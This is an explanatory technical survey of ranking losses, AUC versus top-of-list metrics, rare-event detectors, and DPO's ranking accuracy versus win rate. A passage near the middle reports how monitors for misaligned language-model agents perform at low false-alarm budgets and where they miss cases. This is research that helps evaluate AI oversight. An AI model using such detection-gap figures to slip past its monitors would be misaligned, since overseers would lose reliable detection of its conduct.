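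In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether noise in the correction direction helps. They took two networks partway through training on hinge loss and, at each step, added a small change along that direction with a random sign. Of 40 runs, 8 clearly improved, 19 clearly got worse and 13 showed no clear effect. Changes of the same size in random directions had no clear effect in 38 of 40 runs. The direction evidently matters, but adding the supposedly missing noise hurt more runs than it helped. The weak average gradient is therefore a more convincing explanation for the stalling than the loss of noise.

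### What a start on log loss does

A log-loss warm-up trains the model on log loss for the first part of the run and then switches to pairs. Chen and colleagues prove that it limits severe errors. If L is the mean log loss on positives plus the mean log loss on negatives, then

share of severely misordered pairs ≤ L / log(1 + e^(M/2)).

The proof starts from a pair in which the positive scores at least M below the negative. Either the positive's score is −M/2 or lower, or the negative's is M/2 or higher. That item has a log loss of at least log(1 + e^(M/2)), and if the average loss is small, only a limited share of items can have a loss that large.

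If the mean log loss is 0.3 in each class, L is 0.6, so at most 12% of pairs can be misordered by 10 or more, and at most 28% by 4 or more. For misorderings of any size, the limit is 87%, which is of little use. Log loss therefore limits large misorderings much more tightly than small ones, although AUC counts both equally. The bound also covers only one feature of a bad region, since it does not show that the average gradient will be strong after the switch.

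In a two-parameter simulation, the researchers started training from a point where 40% of pairs were severely misordered. Squared hinge loss alone stalled at an AUC of 0.62 and log loss alone reached 0.91, while 26 steps of log loss followed by squared hinge loss reached 0.98. Squared hinge loss alone also reached 0.98 when training started from a good point. Every step used all the pairs, so there was no batch noise and the stall must have come from the average gradient.

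### Results on 16 tasks

Chen and colleagues then compared log loss with the five pairwise losses on eight image tasks and eight text tasks. They used two image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and two language models, DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used two models on some tasks, which gave 25 combinations of task and model, and averaged the results for each combination over several random seeds. The table shows in how many combinations each pairwise loss had a higher test AUC than log loss.

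| Pairwise loss | Beats log loss when used from the start | Beats log loss after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge | 11 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Squared | 10 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Exponential | 6 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Logistic | 5 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Hinge | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

When used from the start of training, every pairwise loss did worse than log loss in more than half of the combinations. Logistic and exponential loss, which are consistent, beat log loss about as rarely as hinge loss, which is not. The next table gives the average AUC over each model's tasks.

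| Model (number of tasks) | Log loss | Hinge | Hinge after warm-up | Squared hinge | Squared hinge after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (5) | 81.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet121 (4) | 78.1% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| DistilBERT (8) | 78.1% | 72.3% | 77.3% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (8) | 86.2% | 71.8% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |

Hinge loss did worst on the language tasks. In one, Qwen had to distinguish sentences that contradict a given text from neutral ones. Its AUC with hinge loss was 52.0%, barely above chance. Adding the warm-up raised it to 70.4%, still slightly below the 72.4% it reached with log loss.

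The advantage of squared hinge loss depended on how balanced the classes were. Four of the tasks had fewer than 15% positives: rare dog breeds, melanoma, and comments expressing annoyance or fear. After warm-up, squared hinge loss beat log loss in all six combinations involving these tasks, by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. In the 12 combinations that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the classes were balanced or nearly balanced, it did better in six and worse in six, and no difference exceeded 0.7 points. It also did better in the other seven combinations, but some of those tasks had very little data, such as the rice disease task, with 36 training images and 28 test images.

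The comparison also favoured the pairwise losses because they had more settings to tune. For image tasks with warm-up, Chen and colleagues chose among up to 90 combinations of warm-up length and target margin, neither of which applies to log loss. They selected on validation data and reported test results, which avoids the most direct bias, but trying more combinations still gave the pairwise losses a better chance of a good result. The extra tuning may also explain some of the apparent benefit of warm-up, because only the margin could be tuned when training on pairs from the start.

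Their best results were higher than those of the min-max method in the style of Yuan and colleagues in 13 of 17 settings. Several gaps were below 0.1 points, and one of the 13 higher results, 75.44%, is the same as their result for plain log loss.

On iNaturalist, a larger data set with 437,513 training photographs in 8,142 classes, Chen and colleagues measured AUC for each class against all the others and averaged the results. Training with log loss gave an average AUC of 97.7%. Using squared hinge loss from the start gave only 79.9%, below the 88.7% from hinge loss, but using it after warm-up gave 98.1%. Squared hinge loss could therefore fail from a poor starting point even though it weighted severe errors suitably.

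### When training on the true costs does worse

Outside ranking, too, a loss closer to the goal doesn't always give a better result. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, so engineers often multiply the training loss on pneumonia cases by a large factor, which was 99 in this study.

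The alternative is to train on ordinary log loss and adjust the probabilities afterwards. With two classes, a probability p becomes 99p / (99p + 1 − p), so 5% becomes 84%. Autor and colleagues judged both methods by the weighted loss, which weighted training minimises directly. On test images, the average loss was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for later adjustment. Adjustment was better in all five runs and at every stage of training.

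The same held on average for three other conditions visible on X-rays and for two tests on everyday photographs. The gap ranged from 1.4% for one lung condition to 27% for pictures of cats. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score for correct decisions, weighted by their importance, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other conditions.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of a loss. It determines which prediction is best given what the model has learned, and how much the model gains by learning more. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 96% when the true probability is 20%, and 99% when it is 50%. Learning to tell these two cases apart therefore changes the predictions very little and reduces the loss only slightly.

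This explanation may be incomplete for pneumonia, which appeared in only 0.3% of the training images. Most true probabilities were presumably close to zero, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn in that range. A few heavily weighted images could also have contributed by dominating the gradients and making them noisier.

The study concerns the costs of errors, not ranking, and its results do not include AUC. With two classes, the later adjustment is a strictly increasing function of the probability, so it does not change the AUC.

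## When only the top of the list matters

Training on pairs is meant to improve AUC, which counts every misordered pair equally, wherever it is in the list. Someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who can investigate only a few alarms a day, has no reason to weight all pairs equally.

### Metrics for the top of a list

Precision at k is the share of positives among the k highest-scoring items. It does not depend on the order within those k items or on anything ranked below them.

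Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) covers the whole list but gives less weight to lower ranks. An item at rank r contributes (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + r), where the label is the item's relevance grade, starting at 0. When labels are only 0 or 1, a relevant item contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10, and an irrelevant item contributes nothing. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides this total by the highest DCG possible for the same items, so a perfect order scores 1.

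The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, against recall, another name for the true positive rate. The area under it is often computed as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive item.

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, illustrates the conflict between pair counts and these metrics with a list of 16 documents, two of them relevant. The relevant documents start at ranks 1 and 15. Then the upper one moves down three places and the lower one moves up five.

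| | Relevant at ranks 1 and 15 | Relevant at ranks 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs, out of 28 | 13 | 11 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DCG | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| NDCG | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Average precision | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Precision at 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lower document overtakes five irrelevant ones and the upper document falls behind three, so the number of misordered pairs drops by two. But the first result is now irrelevant, which lowers DCG far more than the lower document's move from rank 15 to rank 10 raises it. Precision at 10 rises because the lower document enters the top 10, where every rank counts equally. Even metrics designed for the top of the list can therefore rank the same two lists in opposite orders.

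### How LambdaRank changes the gradient

RankNet, an earlier method from Burges's group at Microsoft, trains on the pairwise logistic loss. If a model is too limited to raise both relevant documents at once, the exchange in the table can lower this loss. NDCG cannot directly replace the pairwise loss because, like AUC, it has no useful gradient.

Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, proposed LambdaRank as a way round this. Gradient descent needs only the gradient, so they defined one directly, without first finding a loss that produces it. At each step, LambdaRank sorts the documents by their current scores. For each pair with different labels, it multiplies RankNet's gradient by the amount NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places.

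If all 16 scores in the first list are almost equal, RankNet's push is about one half for every pair, so each relevant document gets a total upward push of 7 from its 14 pairs. Under LambdaRank, the total is about 2.8 for the document at rank 1 and 0.42 for the one at rank 15. A change that lowers the document at rank 1 to raise the one at rank 15 is therefore much less favorable than under RankNet.

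The effect is weaker when the scores are far apart. The document at rank 1 then gets almost no push from either method, because all its pairs are correctly ordered by a wide margin. LambdaRank still reduces the push on the document at rank 15, from about 13 to 0.83, and concentrates it on pairs with documents near the top. If the first document's lead starts to shrink, LambdaRank pushes it up again with a large weight.

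The evidence that LambdaRank maximises NDCG is experimental. Burges describes a test that moves a trained model's parameters slightly in random directions and checks whether each move lowers the average NDCG on the training queries. If NDCG falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. This is evidence of a local maximum, but a better model could exist further away. LambdaRank also works for other metrics, such as average precision, if the change in that metric is substituted for the change in NDCG.

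LambdaMART, which applies the idea to boosted decision trees, was part of the ensemble that won a track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition. A simpler remedy is to keep the RankNet loss and stop training when NDCG peaks on validation data, which Burges says can work quite well. Yue and Burges (2007) explored estimating the metric's gradient numerically in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*.

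### Which of these metrics have consistent surrogates

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, several convex losses lead to the best AUC. Whether convex losses can do the same for metrics of the top of the list depends on the metric, and a search for "jaguar" shows why. Suppose the engine has two pages about cars and one about the animal. Of every 13 users, 8 want cars and find both car pages relevant, and 5 want the animal. The table gives each metric's average value for the three possible positions of the animal page.

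| Metric | Animal page first | Animal page in the middle | Animal page last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.385 | 0.500 | **0.615** |
| DCG | 1.081 | 1.166 | **1.196** |
| NDCG | **0.811** | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| Average precision | **0.744** | 0.705 | **0.744** |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.397 | **0.455** | 0.449 |

Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page. Here each relevant page satisfies the user half the time, and stopping at rank r scores 1/r. A second car page adds little because the first may already have satisfied the user. ERR is therefore highest when the list alternates between the two meanings, while average precision is highest when the car pages stay together.

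Because of this, no convex loss is consistent with average precision. If slightly more users wanted cars, the animal page would belong at the bottom, and if slightly fewer did, it would belong at the top. At the share in the table, a consistent loss must therefore be lowest for both orders. But when a convex loss is lowest at two sets of scores, it is equally low at every set on the line between them. The animal page ties with a car page somewhere on that line, and breaking the tie at random sometimes puts the animal page in the middle, where average precision is worse.

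In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari used this kind of argument in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* to prove that no convex loss on the scores is consistent for average precision or ERR. ("Calibrated" in the title means consistent and doesn't refer to accurate probabilities.) No such loss is consistent for the number of violated preferences either, when each example is a set of preferences between items that need not come from relevance labels.

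DCG does have consistent convex surrogates. In 2020, Calauzènes and Usunier proved in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that a ranking metric has such a surrogate exactly when a much simpler method works for it. The method assigns each item a suitable target number, trains the model to predict that number with squared loss, and sorts the items by the predictions. It works for AUC, precision at k, DCG and NDCG.

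The target for DCG is the item's gain, 2^label − 1, and the target for NDCG is that gain divided by the best DCG possible for that user. In the jaguar search, each car page has an average NDCG target of 8/13 divided by 1.63, or 0.377, while the animal page has 5/13, or 0.385, so the animal page comes first under NDCG even though most users want cars.

A loss designed for DCG can therefore give the wrong order for NDCG. In *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) found that several common surrogates were inconsistent for NDCG and showed how to correct them. The corrected versions ranked better in their experiments on real data. In *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues described a family of losses that can be adapted to a given metric.

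A non-convex loss can be consistent for average precision or ERR, but it may be hard to minimise. Calauzènes and Usunier sampled random mixtures of labels for eight items and looked for orders that no swap of neighbouring items would improve. For ERR, nearly 70% of the mixtures had more than one such order. They also proved that a broad class of consistent losses for these metrics must have poor local minima for some data.

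The impossibility results rely on labels that depend on one another, as when both car pages are relevant to the same users. If each item's label is instead independent of the others once its inputs are known, putting the more probable of two neighbouring items first is more likely to place a relevant item above an irrelevant one than the reverse. Every metric in the table improves when a relevant item moves above an irrelevant one, so they all have the same best order, with the highest probability of relevance first. Log loss is then consistent for all of them, and conflicts arise only because real models fall short of that order in different ways.

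### How far one metric limits another

How much one metric can suffer while another is nearly perfect is the subject of Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*. They treat items as independent draws, so AUC and NDCG have the same best order. They confirm that even perfect accuracy at a threshold guarantees neither metric when labels are noisy, then bound AUC and NDCG in terms of each other. Let w(r) = 1/log₂(1 + r) be the credit at rank r in a list of n items. For n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the shortfalls from a perfect list satisfy

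NDCG shortfall ≤ [n₊n₋ × (w(1) − w(2)) / ideal DCG] × AUC shortfall

AUC shortfall ≤ [ideal DCG / (n₊n₋ × (w(n − 1) − w(n)))] × NDCG shortfall.

When the number of positives is small and fixed, the factor in the first bound grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the factor in the second grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length. For 1,000 items with ten positives, the factors are about 804 and 32. In long lists, a high NDCG therefore guarantees more about AUC than a high AUC does about NDCG. The opposite is true in Burges's short list, where the factors are 6.3 and 10.9.

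Both bounds can be very loose. If one negative ranks first among the 1,000 items and the ten positives come next, AUC is 0.999. The first bound allows NDCG to fall by 0.81, but NDCG falls by only 0.16, to 0.84. Pu and colleagues present the bounds as exact worst cases, but the first is exact only when there is a single positive. When there are more, a negative that displaces the top positive also pushes the others down, and each of those loses less credit than the top one.

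If nine positives are instead at the top and the tenth is at the very bottom, NDCG is 0.96, higher than before, but AUC is only 0.90. A reader who wants something relevant right away would prefer this list, while someone who must find all ten positives would prefer the earlier one.

Pu and colleagues also trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a data set of film ratings. BPR, which uses the pairwise logistic loss, scored 0.9212 on AUC and 0.2349 on NDCG over the top ten. ListNet, whose loss compares whole lists, scored 0.9207 and 0.2434. The model trained with log loss scored lowest on both metrics, at 0.9047 and 0.2140. The pattern fits their argument, but it comes from one data set, and the AUCs of BPR and ListNet are almost identical.

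### Detectors of rare events

Fraud detectors and monitors for dangerous behaviour by AI systems produce a ranking too, and their users act only on the top of it. What the user experiences is the number of false alarms for each case found:

false alarms per detection = false-alarm rate × (1 − π) / (detection rate × π),

where π is the base rate, and the false-alarm and detection rates are the false and true positive rates.

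If one item in 10,000 is a true case, a million items contain 100 cases and 999,900 negatives. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each detection even if the detector finds every case. A rate of 0.01% produces about 100 false alarms. That is about one per detection if the detector finds every case, and two if it finds half.

AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. Three detectors can therefore all have an AUC of 0.99 and still differ widely in that range. Detector A scores 98% of the positives above every negative and scatters the rest at random among the negatives. Detector B scores every positive above 99% of the negatives but below the other 1%. Detector C's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positives and one for negatives.

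| Detector | Cases found at 0.01% false alarms | False alarms per detection | Cases found at 1% false alarms | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1 | 98% | 102 |
| B | 0% | no detections | 100% | 100 |
| C | 33% | 3 | 83% | 120 |

Anyone working down detector B's list would go through 9,999 false alarms before reaching the first true case, while detector A's list begins with 98 true cases.

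Two measures focus on this region. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the height of the ROC curve at a single point. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, uses a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. Partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, usually divided by that rate so that a perfect detector scores 1. Up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A has a partial AUC of about 0.98 and detector B has 0.

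*PSA*, an online post addressed to alignment researchers, advises using such measures for classifiers that detect misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers intended). It recommends reporting detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which spread out the region near zero. The advice comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 and guesses at random about everyone else is a serious threat, yet its AUC is only about 0.5005.

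*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for monitors of language-model agents. The monitors combine observable information with activations, the numbers a model computes internally. On the MUP test set, the monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of true cases with a false-alarm budget of 5%, and 74% with a budget of 10%. On the LASR test set, the AUC was lower (0.935) but the detection rates were higher (72% and 78%). Neither monitor reached the required 80% at either budget. If only one item in 10,000 were a true case, the MUP monitor could raise nearly 800 false alarms for each detection at the 5% budget.

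Part of the shortfall came from cautious thresholds. On 762 new LASR requests, the combined monitor's actual false-alarm rate was about 2%, although the budget allowed 5%, so a looser threshold would have caught more cases. AUC was also still informative on these requests. Adding activations raised AUC from 0.907 to 0.943 and the detection rate at the 5% budget from 62% to 71%.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports both AUC and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, on the grounds that the detection rate can matter more when monitoring is costly. But even 1% is high for very rare events, and estimating lower false-alarm rates requires many negative examples. For instance, a 0.01% false-alarm rate produces an average of 0.1 false alarms in a test set with 1,000 negatives.

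### Is precision-recall area better for rare events?

Precision depends on the base rate, so the area under the precision-recall curve differs between detectors A and B. When one case in 10,000 is positive, the area is about 0.98 for A and 0.005 for B. Many researchers therefore treat it as the right summary whenever positives are rare. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) does so for a detector of malicious circuitry in computer chips, where 0.63% of the components tested were positive.

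That detector had a precision-recall area of 0.637. At a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, it found 55.6% of the malicious components, or about 40, with no more than 11 false alarms. If one component in 10,000 were malicious, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 18 false alarms per detection, and the precision-recall area would fall even though the detector had not changed.

This dependence makes areas hard to compare across data sets. A detector that scores at random has an expected area roughly equal to the base rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies detectors of faulty tool use by language models, therefore divides the area by the base rate before comparing models.

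McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that rare positives call for precision-recall area. They show that the two areas differ in how they weigh false positives:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / (share of all items scoring above t),

where both averages set the threshold t at the score of each positive in turn. Dividing by the share of items above the threshold gives false positives near the top of the list more weight. It follows that correcting any misordered pair of neighbours raises AUC by the same amount, while precision-recall area rises more if the pair is higher up. In Burges's second list, moving the relevant document at rank 4 up one place adds 0.042 to average precision, and moving the one at rank 10 up one place adds 0.011. Either move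 adds 0.036 to AUC.

Whether the extra weight at the top is useful depends on the task. It suits a drug company that will test only its most promising molecules. But in screening for a dangerous disease, missing a patient does far more harm than raising a false alarm, so the most important mistakes may involve patients with low scores, even if the disease is rare.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour improvements for the group with the higher base rate, because high scores tend to belong to that group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 versions. Choosing by precision-recall area lowered AUC in the group with the 1% base rate, whereas choosing by overall AUC improved it in both groups. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups' base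 rates were similar and showed a mild effect in the expected direction where they differed more.

Their argument does not make AUC a good measure for an alarm that people can check only a few times a day. The top of the list matters there because of that limit. Rarity matters because, when real events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than people can check.

### Choosing the metric by the decision

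Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They choose a metric based on whether each item can be decided separately or a fixed number must be chosen, and on whether the cut-off is known when the model is selected.

| | Each item decided separately | Fixed number of items chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off known | Net benefit | Precision or recall at k |
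| Cut-off uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC or precision-recall area |

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by how harmful they are relative to false negatives. Accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally harmful. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

A team that can review exactly 50 alarms a day would use precision at 50. If each alarm can be handled separately, the choice of detector depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Among a million items, detector A finds 98 of the 100 cases with no false alarms, while detector B finds all 100 with 9,999 false alarms. B is therefore better only if missing one case is worse than raising about 5,000 false alarms.

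AUC also averages over costs, but the weighting depends on the model being evaluated. Flores and colleagues cite a 2009 result by David Hand that, for calibrated scores, AUC reflects the average cost of errors when the thresholds are drawn from the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUC can therefore apply different assumptions about how bad a missed case is, even though the patients or users are the same.

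The Brier score and log loss fix those assumptions in advance. The Brier score weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally, and log loss gives more weight to thresholds near the ends. Either weighting may be wrong for a rare-event alarm. If a missed case is as bad as 5,000 false alarms, the right threshold is a probability of about 0.02%, but the Brier score gives thresholds below 0.1% only a thousandth of its total weight. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range of thresholds. These versions need accurate probabilities within that range, which a detector trained only to rank may not provide.

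## Language models trained on preferences and judged by ranking accuracy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so any two answers can be ranked by probability. Developers often train models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A natural check is whether the trained model gives the better answer the higher probability. This check can disagree with the training loss because the loss trains one score and the check uses another. The mismatch between a pointwise loss and AUC doesn't arise here, because the usual training loss is already pairwise.

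### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the raters preferred. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of this product is the answer's log-likelihood.

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and discourage the trained model from moving too far from it. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to score answers, using the pairwise logistic loss. They then train the language model to maximize the reward its answers receive, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model.

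Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It gives each answer an implicit score:

implicit score = β × (log-likelihood under the trained model − log-likelihood under the reference model).

The positive number β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference model. The DPO loss is the pairwise logistic loss applied to the preferred answer's implicit score minus the other answer's. It therefore measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood, and it does not depend on the reference model.

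### The loss at which a wrong order flips

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out what this difference implies for a single pair. (They are not the Chens behind the survival and pairwise-loss studies.) Let d be the trained model's log-likelihood for the preferred answer minus its log-likelihood for the other one. The order is right when d is at least zero. Let c be the amount by which the reference model favours the worse answer, also in log-likelihood. The implicit scores then differ by β(d + c), so

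DPO loss = −log σ(β(d + c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This loss falls steadily as d rises, and at d = 0 it equals −log σ(βc). The trained model therefore puts a pair in the right order exactly when the pair's loss is at or below that value. Before training, the two models are identical, so every implicit score is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. The table shows how far the loss has to fall when β is 0.1.

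| Reference model favours the worse answer by c | Order is right once the loss is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

At a loss of 0.5, the model has shifted a pair by 4.3 towards the preferred answer, which is enough to flip the first pair but not the other two. If the reference model already had the right order, the order stays right at any loss below 0.693.

The value of c can easily reach 50 because log-likelihoods add up over tokens. If the tokens of an answer have a typical probability of 0.37, each extra token lowers the log-likelihood by about 1. A preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one would then have a log-likelihood about 50 lower, and preferred answers do tend to be longer. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this effect, but nobody knows how to sample text from the resulting scores, so the corrected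 ranking is less informative about what the model will write.

The loss can even fall while ranking accuracy gets worse. Suppose the reference model ranks one pair wrong by a margin of 10 and another right by a margin of 1. If training shifts the first by 9 in the right direction and the second by 2 in the wrong direction, both pairs end up wrong by 1.

| | First pair: lead of preferred answer | Second pair: lead of preferred answer | Mean DPO loss | Ranking accuracy |
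|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −10 | 1 | 0.693 | 50% |
| After | −1 | −1 | 0.570 | 0% |

More training would not necessarily solve the problem. The usual model of preferences, Bradley-Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their underlying rewards. Under this model, Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of all potential raters prefers the better answer, perfectly minimising the DPO loss shifts the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by log(α/(1 − α))/β relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1 and three quarters of raters in agreement, the shift is about 11, which corrects an initial error of 10 but not one of 50. Correcting an error of 50 would take agreement among more than 99.3% of raters. The DPO loss is therefore consistent for the order of the implicit scores, which it trains directly, but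 not for ranking accuracy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

### How often training corrected the order

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their figures are out of date. On most of the common preference data sets, models trained with DPO or RLHF had a ranking accuracy below 60%. UltraFeedback, one of these sets, has four answers to each prompt, and a model's ranking counted as correct only if all four were in the right order. Random guessing would succeed once in 24 attempts, so low figures on UltraFeedback aren't comparable with low figures on the other sets.

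The researchers also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would have produced on a set of prompts where several people had judged each pair. This ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
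| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. They are probably somewhat too large, because the calculation took the true share α to be just under 1 whenever all the raters of a pair agreed. With α that high, an ideal model would overcome almost any initial error, but agreement among a few raters is only weak evidence that α is so close to 1. Correcting for length raises every model's accuracy by 11 to 14 points, which explains another part of the gaps.

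Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless conversations, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs during training. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly. Most of the fall in loss came from pairs already in the right order, whose margin kept growing, and from pairs that stayed in the wrong order but by a smaller margin. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

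The formula explains this well. Most of the pairs that the trained models ranked correctly were ones the reference models also ranked correctly, and the pairs that were hardest to correct had much longer answers. The training experiments used a single data set, but the threshold follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any pair.

### Ranking accuracy or win rate

These results do not show that the models learned nothing from preferences. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could learn to rank other people's answers accurately and still write bad answers itself.

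The more common measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own answers to those of an opponent, such as the reference model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of Pythia's answers at various points in DPO training. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling, but the win rate dropped.

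They saw the same pattern when they multiplied the reference model's part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. At 0, the reference model drops out and the loss trains the same likelihoods that ranking accuracy compares, so the threshold is 0.693 for every pair. Removing the mismatch makes wrong pairs easier to flip, but the models that moved furthest from the reference again had higher ranking accuracy and a lower win rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the likelihoods of fixed answers too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired earlier.

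Two of the same researchers, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later made a general case for win rate in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data alone. First, for any given prompt and pair of answers, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer to the opponent's. Second, each case must count in proportion to how often users send that prompt and how often the model and the opponent give those answers to it. They prove that only the win rate, or an average of the preference probabilities rescaled by an increasing function, meets both conditions.

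Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it uses a fixed list of answers, including some that the model would almost never write. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, raters always prefer A to B and B to C, and the training data contain only the pair A–B. The model's answers are judged against the reference model's, and identical answers count as half a win.

| | Reference model | After training |
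|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of C | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| DPO loss on A–B (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.635 |
| Ranking accuracy on A–B | 0% | 100% |
| Win rate | 50% | 28.5% |

The loss and the ranking accuracy both improve, but most of the probability has moved to the worst answer, which never appears in the training data. Zhang and Ranganath show that a model can have a lower DPO loss and also a lower win rate, even when it is trained on fresh answers from the current model, because the loss is still not an average of preference probabilities. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of DPO loss.

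The proof is convincing if one accepts its conditions, but the result depends mostly on the second condition, which makes every evaluation an average. A developer worried about rare but terrible answers has good reason to want something other than an average. Win rates also depend on the opponent and the judge, and language models used as judges have known biases.

Aiming more directly at the win rate did not reliably raise it either. Zhang and Ranganath count RLHF as a form of win-rate optimisation, and in their experiments with Pythia 2.8B it fell well short of what its ideal solution would achieve. They then replaced the learned reward model with the judge that had labelled the data and would decide the final win rate. They compared the two on two data sets with four values of β, and using the judge gave a lower win rate in all eight comparisons, in one case 42% instead of 70%. Part of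 the difference may be noise, because the version with the judge compared each answer with only one random answer from the opponent. Across all their variants, how far training had lowered the loss it was minimising predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

### A theorem about near-ties

With an unrestricted model, the implicit scores end up in the right order as the DPO loss approaches its lowest possible value, by Gao and Zhou's theorem on pairwise losses. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers models from a restricted family, such as neural networks of a given design, and proves that for certain families, no standard preference loss gives any useful guarantee. However close the loss comes to the lowest value possible in the family, the share of misordered pairs can still be 100%.

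The proof's main assumption is that for any small number ε, there is some pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the family. Two nearly synonymous answers might be such a pair. The proof puts all the data on that pair, with one answer always preferred. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the best model in the family has a loss of at least 0.688, and a model that gives every answer a score of zero has a loss of 0.693. The second model is within 0.005 of the best possible loss, but it ties the two answers, which the theorem counts as an error, so its error is 100%. A smaller ε brings the two losses as close together as we like, while the error stays at 100%.

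This worst case has little to do with ordinary preference data. The distribution contains only a near-tie, and the model wrongly treats two almost identical answers as equal. If such pairs made up 1% of a data set, getting them all wrong would add only one percentage point to the error.

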